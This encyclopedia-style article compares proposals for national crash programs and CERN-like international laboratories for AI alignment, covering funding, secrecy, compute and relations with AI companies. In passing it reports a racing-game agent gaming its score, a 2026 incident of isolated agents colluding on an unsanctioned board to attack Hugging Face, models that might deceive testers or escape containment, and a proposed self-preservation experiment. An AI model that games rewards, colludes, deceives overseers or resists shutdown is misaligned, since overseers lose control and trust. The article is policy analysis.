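# Proposals for a Manhattan Project or CERN-style program for AI alignment

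## What do the Manhattan Project and CERN stand for in this debate?

Since about 2017, researchers, commentators and politicians have proposed that governments pay for one large, centralized program to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Most name it after a twentieth-century physics institution. Some ask for a Manhattan Project, after the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and others for a CERN, after the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. The two institutions differed in who paid, who gave the orders, who could read the results and how fast the work had to go. People who use the same name for an AI program often disagree on those points.

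### The alignment problem

Alignment is the research problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult partly because developers cannot write down everything they want, so they pick something they can measure and train the system to increase it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at the AI company OpenAI, described an example of this going wrong in 2016. They had trained a system to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and wanted it to win races. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, so they used the score as the training signal. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

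Anyone watching the screen could see that fault, but chatbots are harder to check. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot verify an answer may reward one that merely sounds right. This problem grows as AI systems take on work that their supervisors cannot follow, and it would be worst with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers usually distinguish alignment from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

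### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project grew out of a fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following month. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Congressional Research Service (2009) identified four things that set this effort and the moon landings apart from less successful federal programs: money, a threat that politicians took seriously, a single clear goal, and a government that was itself the customer, so the bomb didn't have to find buyers in a market.

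One man, General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers, commanded the Manhattan Project. He had total authority over it and could draw on the full resources of the Treasury, according to an account of his leadership hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. The Congressional Research Service converted that to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, while the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts it at $30–50 billion in current dollars. Spending as a share of the economy is probably a better measure of the country's effort. In the peak year it reached about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), which *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) converted to about $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020. With American GDP now at roughly $30 trillion, the same share would be about $120 billion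 a year.

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report that the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* So many workers quit or lost their jobs that the project made about 610,000 hires in all, and Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Few of them did research. The design laboratory at Los Alamos and the smaller sites grouped with it had a couple of thousand staff at most. Los Alamos received 4 percent of the money, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and the plutonium, received about 80 percent. People who call for a new Manhattan Project tend to picture the laboratory, but a literal copy would spend most of its budget on industrial plant. For AI, that would presumably mean compute,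 the specialized chips and computing time used to train and run models.

Wellerstein gives those cost shares in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, a Federation of American Scientists essay that treats secrecy as the policy that shaped all the others. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds to avoid having to defend it before Congress, and officials turned away congressmen who asked about the project. Few people were in a position to object when the cost reached five times the $400 million guessed by Vannevar Bush, the project's scientific patron in Washington. The purpose shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan, with just as little debate. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite the secrecy.

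Wellerstein thinks only an existential threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb could justify another Manhattan Project. Many advocates of an alignment program think AI poses a threat at least that large, so his condition does not rule one out. His complaint about accountability is harder for them to answer, because a secret program to make AI safe could drift from its purpose just as the bomb program did.

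### CERN

The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949. According to Konrad Seifert's short history of CERN's founding, it took almost four and a half years from that proposal for twelve states to negotiate and ratify a treaty. The treaty, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), entered into force on 29 September 1954. The diplomacy alone took longer than the Manhattan Project took to go from approval to a working bomb.

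Article II of the CERN Convention confines the laboratory to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Advocates rarely mention an exception to this openness, which lets a member state withhold its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

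CERN's member states pay according to national income. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025 (GOV.SI, *Slovenia officially becomes 25th member of CERN*, 2025). CERN set the members' total contributions for 2026 at 1.232 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany owes 20.4 percent, the United Kingdom 15.1 percent and Slovenia less than 0.3 percent. Every member state has one vote in the Council, which approves programs and budgets. The staff answer only to CERN and may not take instructions from any government.

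This money gives the members access to machines that most of them could not afford alone. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of particles collide. CERN puts its cost at 4.98 billion francs, or 6.51 billion with CERN's share of the detectors and computing. The Council approved construction in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008. International collaborations of scientists run the experiments, and the United States, Japan and India helped pay for the collider without being member states.

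In an AI version of CERN, compute would take the place of the accelerator. The analogy is imperfect because no company owns a collider that rivals CERN's, while several AI companies already own more compute than any university or public laboratory could match.

### Grants, missions and crash programs

Most academic researchers encounter public funding as grants. An agency announces a field to fund, researchers propose their own questions, and reviewers choose among the proposals. Nobody is responsible for ensuring that the field reaches a particular result by a particular date.

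A mission program is research organized around one stated goal, with central direction, a dedicated budget and a deadline. The European Commission (2024) describes the original form of the model as having centralized decisions, strong leadership and a public agency that acts as coordinator, single buyer and main operator. In practice, agencies mix this approach with research that has no such set goal. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes an ongoing dispute over the budget of the US National Institutes of Health. Members of Congress and patient lobbies want money directed at particular diseases, while many biomedical scientists reply that researchers can't target a disease well before they understand it. The institutes fund both kinds of work.

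A crash program is a mission program that spends far more than normal to finish sooner. For AI, Levin and Maas set the rough threshold at ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, with the aim of doing a decade or more of work in a few years. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both crash programs, and spending on each peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP. The Human Genome Project also had a definite goal, but it spent the equivalent of $400 million a year for 13 years, which makes it a mission program but not a crash program. A crash program doesn't have to be secret or based at a remote site. Levin and Maas think a modern equivalent could be spread across many places or could work through covert support for private firms.

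CERN has no final product and no deadline for discoveries, and the scientists who use its machines bring their own questions. A proposal for an AI laboratory with a single goal and a deadline borrows CERN's name and perhaps its membership rules, but the laboratory would work like the Apollo program.

Foray and colleagues think the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the wrong models for most present-day problems. In both, the agency that paid for the technology also used it, and the program ended once the technology worked. Problems such as climate change and disease need sustained work by many parties, and most of those who decide whether to adopt a new technology will not have funded the research. Energy research illustrates the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service counted $118 billion of federal spending on energy technology over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo cost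 and over five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The energy program had conflicting goals, and its customers were private firms that could ignore the results.

Advocates see alignment as urgent in the way the bomb was. But its customers seem more like those for energy technology, because the people who would have to use a new alignment method work mostly at private companies. A program could avoid this problem by building the most advanced models itself, though that would make it a very different program.

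### Two projects with one name

The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" can refer to solving alignment or to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival country does, and these aims can conflict. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that a Manhattan Project-style effort would be enough to build AGI, and in 2024 a US congressional commission called for such a program to build it.

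The clearest difference between the aims is timing. A crash program for AGI tries to make AGI arrive sooner, but an alignment program has to finish before AGI arrives, so speeding up AGI by a year leaves the alignment program a year less. A country that wants AGI for strategic advantage also has a reason to keep it from others, whereas a reliable alignment method does the most good if every developer uses it, including rivals. Some proposals combine the two aims on the grounds that whoever builds the most advanced systems is best placed to make them safe. From here on, "alignment program" means one whose stated goal is alignment, whatever else it builds.

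### Four choices

Even among programs for alignment, the proposals differ on four points, and the historical names settle fewer of them than one might expect.

In this debate, the Manhattan Project stands for a national program and CERN for an international one. A single government can start quickly and keep control, as the United States did under Roosevelt. A group of states has to agree on funding shares, votes and a site before research can start, but it gets more money and talent, and other countries have less reason to see the program as a bid for advantage.

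Whether a program is secret or open is a separate question from whether it is national or international. Apollo, for example, was a national program that pursued its goal in public. A program can also be open about some things and secret about others. A laboratory could publish its safety methods but guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

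A program could do only safety research, or it could also build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Researchers who don't build frontier models have to get access to them from the companies that do. Researchers who build their own don't depend on those companies, but they need far more compute and add to the capabilities that worry them.

A program could work alongside AI companies, leaving them free to develop AI and offering them its results, or it could take over frontier development, with the companies excluded or working under contract. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to this choice because it had no existing industry to displace and relied on industrial contractors throughout.

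The last two choices constrain each other. A program that replaced the companies and did only safety research would leave nobody building frontier models. States would have to enforce this halt on every developer, including those outside the program.

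## What have advocates of a national crash program asked for?

In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, published one of the most detailed plans for a national crash program on AI safety. He made the case in a Politico essay and gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). GPT-4 had come out two months earlier. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI by 2026, whereas two years earlier they had expected it around 2040. Hammond concluded that the government had no time for its usual interagency process and public comment periods.

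### Hammond's joint venture with the companies

Hammond did not want the state to push the AI companies aside. He wanted it to compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, with officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency overseeing it. The venture would have five functions:

1. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and stop racing each other.
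2. The government would build its own high-security data centers with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
3. The companies would have to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test any model that posed safety risks inside those secure facilities.
4. Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the inner workings of large models such as GPT-4.
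5. Government agencies would get a cloud platform for training models on their own sensitive data, which Hammond also saw as a hedge against corporate power.

The first job would be to decide which work the venture controlled. Hammond proposed tiers like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Green work uses or extends existing models. It included nearly every commercial AI product of the time, and companies could continue it freely. Orange work means building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing it would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its model weights private. Red work is the AI equivalent of gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. This tier would include the largest training runs, which companies could do only in the government's secure data centers.

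Training compute could mark the boundary between tiers because it is easy to measure. Hammond pointed out that the threshold would have to fall whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. This could be hard, since the company that made the discovery would know first and have a reason to keep quiet. The disclosure rules would also bind every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the venture. Hammond presented his project as an alternative to heavy regulation and criticized licensing in particular, but the red tier would in effect require a license for the most powerful models.

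### Training models that the market would not pay for

Hammond argued for public money because companies neglect unprofitable research. His main example was interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did. Companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse. Since much interpretability research is slow manual work, Hammond thought most of the new data centers could serve as a kind of jobs program for it. Existing alignment groups such as Redwood Research would help set priorities, or might even run the project.

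He also wanted the government to build "models far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Companies train models when they expect to earn back the cost, so a government that paid for a larger model early would learn what such models can do years before companies could afford to build them. Researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave, which he considered too risky for a private firm. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and thought several billion dollars would let the government build models well beyond what was economical for companies.

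That price is out of date, because the companies now own so much compute that a government would have to catch up with them before it could gain a lead of several years.

Hammond knew that such a run might produce a superintelligence nobody could control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if development continues as it is, had warned of this. Hammond preferred to test the possibility under controlled conditions, where researchers might detect hostile behavior by an AI. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, Hammond argued, then "we're either dead anyway" or the project finds solid evidence for shutting AI development down.

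Hammond's "dead anyway" reasoning conflicts with his reason for training the model, which is to build it years before companies would. If the model escaped and caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe would also come years early, and people would lose time in which alignment research might have succeeded or governments might have agreed to stop. His reasoning works only if those years were worthless, but he wanted to spend them on alignment research.

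The project can hope to find solid evidence only if its containment holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over the internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, and a real air gap would have closed that route. The attack is therefore weak evidence against Hammond's design, though it shows that a leading developer can be wrong about whether its agents are isolated. An air gap also cannot stop a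 model from deceiving the people who work with it. If a dangerous model behaved well in the tests, the project would be falsely reassured, and Hammond's argument leaves out this possibility.

If the project did catch a dangerous model, somebody would still have to act on the finding. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, and in September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A more frightening demonstration might change more minds. But Hammond's red projects would be top secret, and he did not explain how the government would show the evidence to the public or to other countries, which would also have to stop.

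His case for interpretability research still holds despite these objections, as does much of his case for training flawed models on purpose, because researchers can do both with models no stronger than the ones companies already sell.

### Projects with a narrower or wider purpose

In the same month, a sociologist and statistician at the University of Chicago proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon. It would be a government-funded international research effort, more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. An open letter that March had asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The sociologist found the idea compelling but politically infeasible, because the potential profits were so large and machine learning software so hard to regulate, and argued that if governments could not hold capabilities back, they could at least fund faster safety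 research.

Hammond and the Salon author both thought a pause was unrealistic, but they drew opposite conclusions about building stronger models. The Salon author wanted the project to stay "laser-focused on safety and alignment", since otherwise it would also speed up capabilities. The author was worried about training AI on people's ratings, because many different goals could produce the same pleasing outputs in a laboratory, and argued that most of those goals would turn out badly in a superintelligence acting in the world.

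The Salon essay leaves the form of the project open. It could be a single air-gapped site for researchers and hardware, somewhat like Los Alamos. The author would also accept large grants to safety laboratories at several universities, which would be ordinary academic funding on a larger scale. The essay also suggests cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment, though somebody would have to judge whether an entry had really solved the problem. A government could support the San Francisco Project while committing to little more than a goal and a large budget.

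*A+AI* (Byrd, 2024), a paper on the threats that algorithms and AI pose to society, lists a crash research project among four steps the US government should take as soon as possible. The project's main near-term goal would be to make chatbots and similar systems reliable and explainable. Other near-term goals include better watermarks and deepfake detection. Alignment is a longer-term goal, and Byrd wants philosophers involved because it is hard even to specify which goals are compatible with human wellbeing.

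Byrd wanted the project under international control, perhaps through the network of government AI safety institutes that was then forming. He thought the American institute was poorly suited to run it because it belonged to one country and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly sets standards. One experiment he suggested is close to Hammond's red tier. Researchers would give a frontier model the goal of preserving itself, put it in an air-gapped environment, and then try to destroy the model to see how it responded.

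### How many researchers, and which ones?

Byrd tried to estimate how large a crash project should be. He estimated that about 500 people worked on AI safety in 2024 and between 50,000 and 100,000 on the rest of AI, a ratio of one to 100 at best. He took his target from a 2023 appeal in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That share would mean one safety researcher for every two others. Starting from a more generous published ratio of one to 30, Byrd concluded that the world needed at least 15 times as many safety researchers. By his own headcount, it would need 25,000 to 50,000, or 50 to 100 times as many as there were.

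The calculation treats a share of the budget as a share of the staff, which is doubtful because so much AI spending goes to compute. Byrd also noted that the Manhattan Project employed some 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers. Few of them did research, so the project is a precedent for a research staff closer to the couple of thousand at Los Alamos than to 40,000.

Byrd addressed the objection that thousands of researchers would disagree about what to do. He replied that the project should begin with a small team to clarify the task, and should then grow quickly. He did not say how the team would know when the task was clear enough to start hiring.

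*Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, a short pitch from 2022, proposed bringing hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers together at one site, with as much compute as the top AI companies have. It was entered in a competition for project ideas run by the Future Fund, a charity partly funded by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Staff would work in small teams, and the site would be chosen for its safety from global catastrophes and would provide good housing, food and healthcare. Students would receive stipends and mentoring comparable to those of a doctoral program or a first job in industry.

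The institute would also hire leading capabilities researchers away from AI companies to slow the companies down. Whether this works depends on how easily the companies can replace them, and on whether the recruits give up capabilities research once they can use the institute's compute. One forum user who liked the idea warned that the Manhattan Project was an awkward model because people associate it so strongly with offensive weapons. Four years later, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) complained more broadly that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

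Greg Colbourn thought a few exceptional people might matter more than thousands of good ones. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn 2023) proposed a prestigious fellowship that would pay someone like the mathematician Terence Tao around $5 million to spend a year on alignment. Colbourn drafted the plan between November 2021 and November 2022 and described it as perhaps a precursor to a Manhattan Project for alignment. A panel of alignment researchers would choose the fellows, and their pay would not depend on results. They could begin with a two-week retreat and then work from wherever they liked. Colbourn thought a lone genius had a better chance with alignment than with climate change, because a new energy source has to spread across the world before it helps, whereas an alignment method might need only a small group of experts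 to accept it and the builders of the first AGI to use it.

Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea, arguing that prizewinners tend to come from fields where people quickly find out whether a result is right, and that they might do much worse without that feedback. He also argued that neither they nor the people paying them could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn answered that somebody should run the experiment. He had one encouraging example: Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, joined OpenAI to work on alignment after readers of his blog asked what it would take and a researcher there made him an offer. This shows that a direct request can bring in a famous scientist, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's doubt about what such people would achieve afterwards.

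Colbourn admitted that his fellows might advance capabilities by accident. Before publishing the plan in March 2023, he approached people and organizations privately but found too little interest. By then he also thought a global moratorium on AGI development was more urgent, but he still wanted someone to try the fellowship.

### A project that starts late

van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, described an emergency project without recommending one. He said explicitly that he was not arguing that it was likely or desirable. In his scenario, leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is a few months or years away. A project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars then hires dozens of them to build AGI safely before a company builds it without enough care. Its staff already agree on what the problem is, and they have a small set of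 theories and tools that amount to a rough roadmap.

He worked backward from this scenario to ask what research would have to exist by then. He thought the project would have failed in 2022 because few top scientists would have wanted to join and they would have had no roadmap. He doubted that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top scientists could solve alignment in a few years, partly because conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people. So he wanted two kinds of work done in advance. Some researchers would make the danger clear enough that leading scientists agreed on what had to be solved. Others would narrow down the possible approaches until a large team could take one and scale it up quickly.

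Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, considered a version that companies would carry out without a government. He preferred a global pause and saw this plan as a fallback if the world failed to agree on one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop advancing together and spend their lead over less careful rivals on alignment research. Just before the rivals caught up, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. The lead might be six months or only two, far less than the few years that van Merwijk thought too short, but AI systems close to superintelligence would be helping the researchers, which would be a large advantage. Alexander called the plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one if the race could not be stopped.

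### The proposals on the four choices

The table compares the programs proposed from 2022 to 2024 on the four choices from the previous section. "Open question" means that the proposal does not settle that choice.

| Program | National or international | Secret or open | Safety research or frontier models | Relation to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's joint venture | National, as a first step toward an international framework | Top secret for red work, with testbeds for outside scientists | Both | Companies keep green and orange work but must do red work at government sites |
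| San Francisco Project (Salon) | International | Open question | Safety research only | Alongside them |
| Alignment institute of 2022 | Open question | Open question | Alignment research with industry-level compute | Alongside them, while hiring away their staff |
| Byrd's crash project | International | Open question | Mainly safety research, with a possible frontier-model experiment | Alongside them |
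| van Merwijk's scenario | Open question | Open question | Builds AGI itself | Tries to finish before them |

Colbourn's fellowship is too small to raise most of these questions. Only Hammond said which parts of his program would be secret.

### Calls in 2026

Craig Scott, a Canadian law professor and former member of Parliament, revived the comparison on 24 November 2026 at an AI policy summit in Ottawa, where he called for a response to AI's risks on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) expanded on the argument ten days later. It argued that the public's distrust of AI is rational and that many people understand the commercial, political and military pressures driving the technology. Scott quoted an anonymous AI leader at a large technology company who had written in the Guardian that firms were rushing out products and sidelining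 the managers responsible for safety. He also cited reports that AI companies might have made a discovery that would let attackers break widely used encryption.

Bengio had just written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Scott linked the letter to efforts to buy time for safer kinds of AI and for regulation to catch up. Hammond, by contrast, had wanted the heads of those companies to help write the national safety protocols. If Scott is right about the industry, Hammond's proposal would give a large role to people whose incentives favor speed.

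Canada has begun to spend money on this kind of research. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is developing AI that it intends to be safe from the start. Canada's AI Safety Institute received another $50 million. At the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, Canada alone would spend roughly $13 billion a year.

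Many of the proposals in Washington that September were for rules. The Frontier Act would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, as the Hindustan Times reported. The Stop Rogue AI Act came closer to commissioning safety research. According to WLRN, it would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents, and to turn those methods into guidelines for organizations that use agents.

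## What would a CERN for AI safety be?

Calls for a CERN for AI are older than most of the national plans and did not begin as safety proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, first publicly proposed the idea at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He was thinking mostly about medicine. In October 2023, Marcus recalled in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* that he had argued that some problems in AI might be too complex for any one laboratory, and that companies like Google and Facebook had too little to gain from solving them.

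In 2023 Marcus made the same case for safety. Every large technology company was working on safety by then, but he thought they had little to show for it. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, that users could not get it to break its rules, or that it would anticipate harm from the actions it recommended. He wanted attention to present dangers, such as criminals using language models, as well as to the risk of losing control of AGI.

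His original argument only partly applies here, because developers already have a commercial reason to fix chatbots that invent facts. The case for public money is stronger for alignment research that would be useful only for systems more capable than any now on sale.

### One label, several institutions

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI". A commenter on the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* summarizes the catalogue in a reply he says he wrote with the AI model Claude. This second-hand summary lists four meanings of the label: a publicly funded counterweight to the AI companies, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

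Other examples also show how widely the meanings vary. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, uses CERN as a model for an international body that would study AI's risks, so that its findings could guide regulation and new questions could guide the next round of research. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the International Computation and AI Network, launched by Switzerland, which pools compute, data and talent from partners around the world. The network is decentralized, so it has no equivalent of CERN's site outside Geneva. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, though Airbus, unlike CERN, is a company that sells aircraft in competition with Boeing.

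*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, sorts the competing visions into five concepts. RAND also proposed comparing their value using Porter's five forces, a business strategy model that looks at the pressure on an organization from existing rivals, newcomers, substitutes for its product, suppliers and customers.

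A public laboratory that did only safety research would be in a weak position, because it would need AI companies both to supply the models it studied and to adopt the methods it developed. Those companies' own safety teams would be the obvious alternative to it. A laboratory that trained frontier models itself would instead compete with the companies for chips and engineers.

### A safety laboratory that borrows its models

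The most careful design for a pure safety laboratory was the AI Safety Project, proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The eleven co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and people who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper described four possible international institutions, of which only the AI Safety Project was modeled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. Of the other three, a commission would look for scientific consensus on AI's risks and opportunities, a governance organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it.

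The AI Safety Project would recruit leading researchers and engineers and give them ample compute and access to companies' advanced models. The staff would measure how well aligned those models are and what dangerous things they can do, and would look for training methods that reduce the dangers. They would also work on safe deployment, including security, monitoring and accident response. Ho and colleagues saw safety research as a public good that tends to be underfunded. They hoped the project's international standing would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety.

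The project would not have to be a treaty organization like CERN. Ho and colleagues expected that the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, because governments elsewhere differed in how seriously they took the risks. Membership would widen later, so that developers around the world would recognize and use the research. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could own other inventions collectively or license them cheaply, giving countries another reason to join.

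The project would get its models by agreement with the developers, so a company could refuse, and Ho and colleagues saw good reasons why one might. A visiting researcher could copy the model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these would hurt the company and could spread a dangerous technology. The project might reduce the risk by restricting membership, limiting what each researcher could see, and reviewing work internally.

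Some kinds of research also need less access than others. Researchers can often design tests or attack a model to find flaws through an API, an interface that lets them send the model questions and receive its answers. Interpretability research needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Neither kind of access is enough for the work companies would be most reluctant to allow, such as trying a new alignment method on the most capable model while it is still in training. Researchers can develop the method on an older model, but they would still need to test it on the new one.

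Ho and colleagues also worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies. Those researchers may do better work close to the people building the models, and the companies need safety experts on staff. Joint appointments could help, but the paper leaves open whether the project would be the most effective way to make progress. Its summary table lists safety research as "maybe" helping to ensure safe development, and as doing nothing by itself to manage geopolitical rivalry.

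Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, examined a similar body and reached a similar conclusion, that researchers would need access to the models, their training data and information about their design. AI companies had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House thought it unclear how much those promises would mean without legal requirements. It also warned that a laboratory dependent on the companies could fall under their influence.

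Chatham House thought CERN's constitution might offer some protection, because the member states share control and intergovernmental status shields the organization from political pressure better than a national laboratory. That would help if a government wanted to distort the research, but much less if a company refused to hand over a model, because a council vote would not bind the company. The member states would have to pass their own disclosure laws to compel it.

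An AI laboratory could probably start work sooner than a particle collider. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, but a data center consists of many similar machines, so its owner can start with some and add more. Chatham House doubted that the research would fit the CERN pattern as well, because safety partly concerns values and social effects, and some harms appear only after people use a model. Even a well-equipped laboratory could therefore study only part of the problem.

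### An open laboratory

In March 2023, LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, petitioned governments to fund an international supercomputing center comparable in scale to CERN, with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Researchers there would train large open-source models, whose weights anyone could download, so nobody would need a company's permission to study them. The petition also called for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts could do the riskiest work.

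A university group that wants to study a model's internals would benefit a lot from this. But releasing weights becomes a problem as the models improve, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. At some level of capability, the center would have to stop releasing its best models or accept that users could remove their safeguards. The graded laboratories suggest that LAION saw part of this difficulty, but outside researchers would again need permission to work in them, this time from the center.

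### One facility for all frontier work

The Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would remove the dependence on companies by ending their frontier work. An essay in TIME proposed it in 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. MAGIC would be the world's only facility for developing advanced AI. Governments would make it illegal for anyone else to pursue AGI, and would support this ban with a global moratorium on training any AI with more than a set amount of compute.

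Most AI research would continue as before. Like Hammond, the essay compares the riskiest work to dangerous research in biology. MAGIC would share breakthroughs externally only after showing they were safe, and would distribute the benefits among all signatory countries. With no competitors, it could spend as long as it needed on safety.

MAGIC would share CERN's multinational ownership but little else. CERN has to publish its results, and physicists elsewhere are free to build their own accelerators. MAGIC's monopoly and its ban on outside work have more in common with early plans for the international control of atomic energy. CERN's success is therefore a precedent only for multinational ownership, which is the easier half of the plan.

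The essay gives no test for deciding that a breakthrough is safe to share and does not explain how governments would make an unwilling country obey the moratorium, though these are the harder parts of the proposal. A similar design from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, does address enforcement. One facility would host all frontier training runs, and a separate inspection agency would supervise the sharing of its models. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could build up large amounts of compute, because the others would face restrictions on importing chips. This would give countries a reason to cooperate, as long as they cannot make enough advanced chips themselves.

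### Brundage's merger in stages

Miles Brundage co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues and later left OpenAI, where he had worked on policy. His proposal in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* went far beyond the AI Safety Project's use of borrowed models. He wanted a small but growing coalition of companies and countries to combine their frontier work in four steps. He expected the steps to overlap in practice but thought the order mattered, because pooling capabilities first would make it easier to steal the results before anyone knew how to handle them.

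The coalition would begin with security, developing chips and data centers that resist theft and tampering until it met the highest of RAND's levels for protecting model weights. Governments would need to pressure chipmakers, because AI companies competing for scarce chips have little bargaining power. An agency such as the US National Security Agency might regularly try to break in. The coalition might also divide up its technical secrets so that one leaker could not reveal everything. Brundage would count this step as a success if nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. He did not want the project itself to be secret, because openness would let outside critics find flaws in its design, and secrecy would make other countries suspect a race.

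Safety research comes next. Companies would attack one another's models to find flaws, which they rarely let competitors do. Outside scientists would study the most capable models on site or through special interfaces. AI systems would do some of the research themselves under supervision. Members would also merge their policies for scaling up AI, and would ask experts, governments and the public how much risk to accept. Brundage's example of such a risk was a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for reaching the next level of capability.

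The coalition would only then pool its compute, engineers and technical secrets to build AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence". Brundage called this the most dangerous step if done carelessly. He expected progress to speed up because companies could combine methods they had kept from each other, and compute could move from safety research to capabilities. Finally, the coalition would spread the benefits around the world. It could offer remote access to its best models, place weaker ones in secure data centers abroad, and release some openly.

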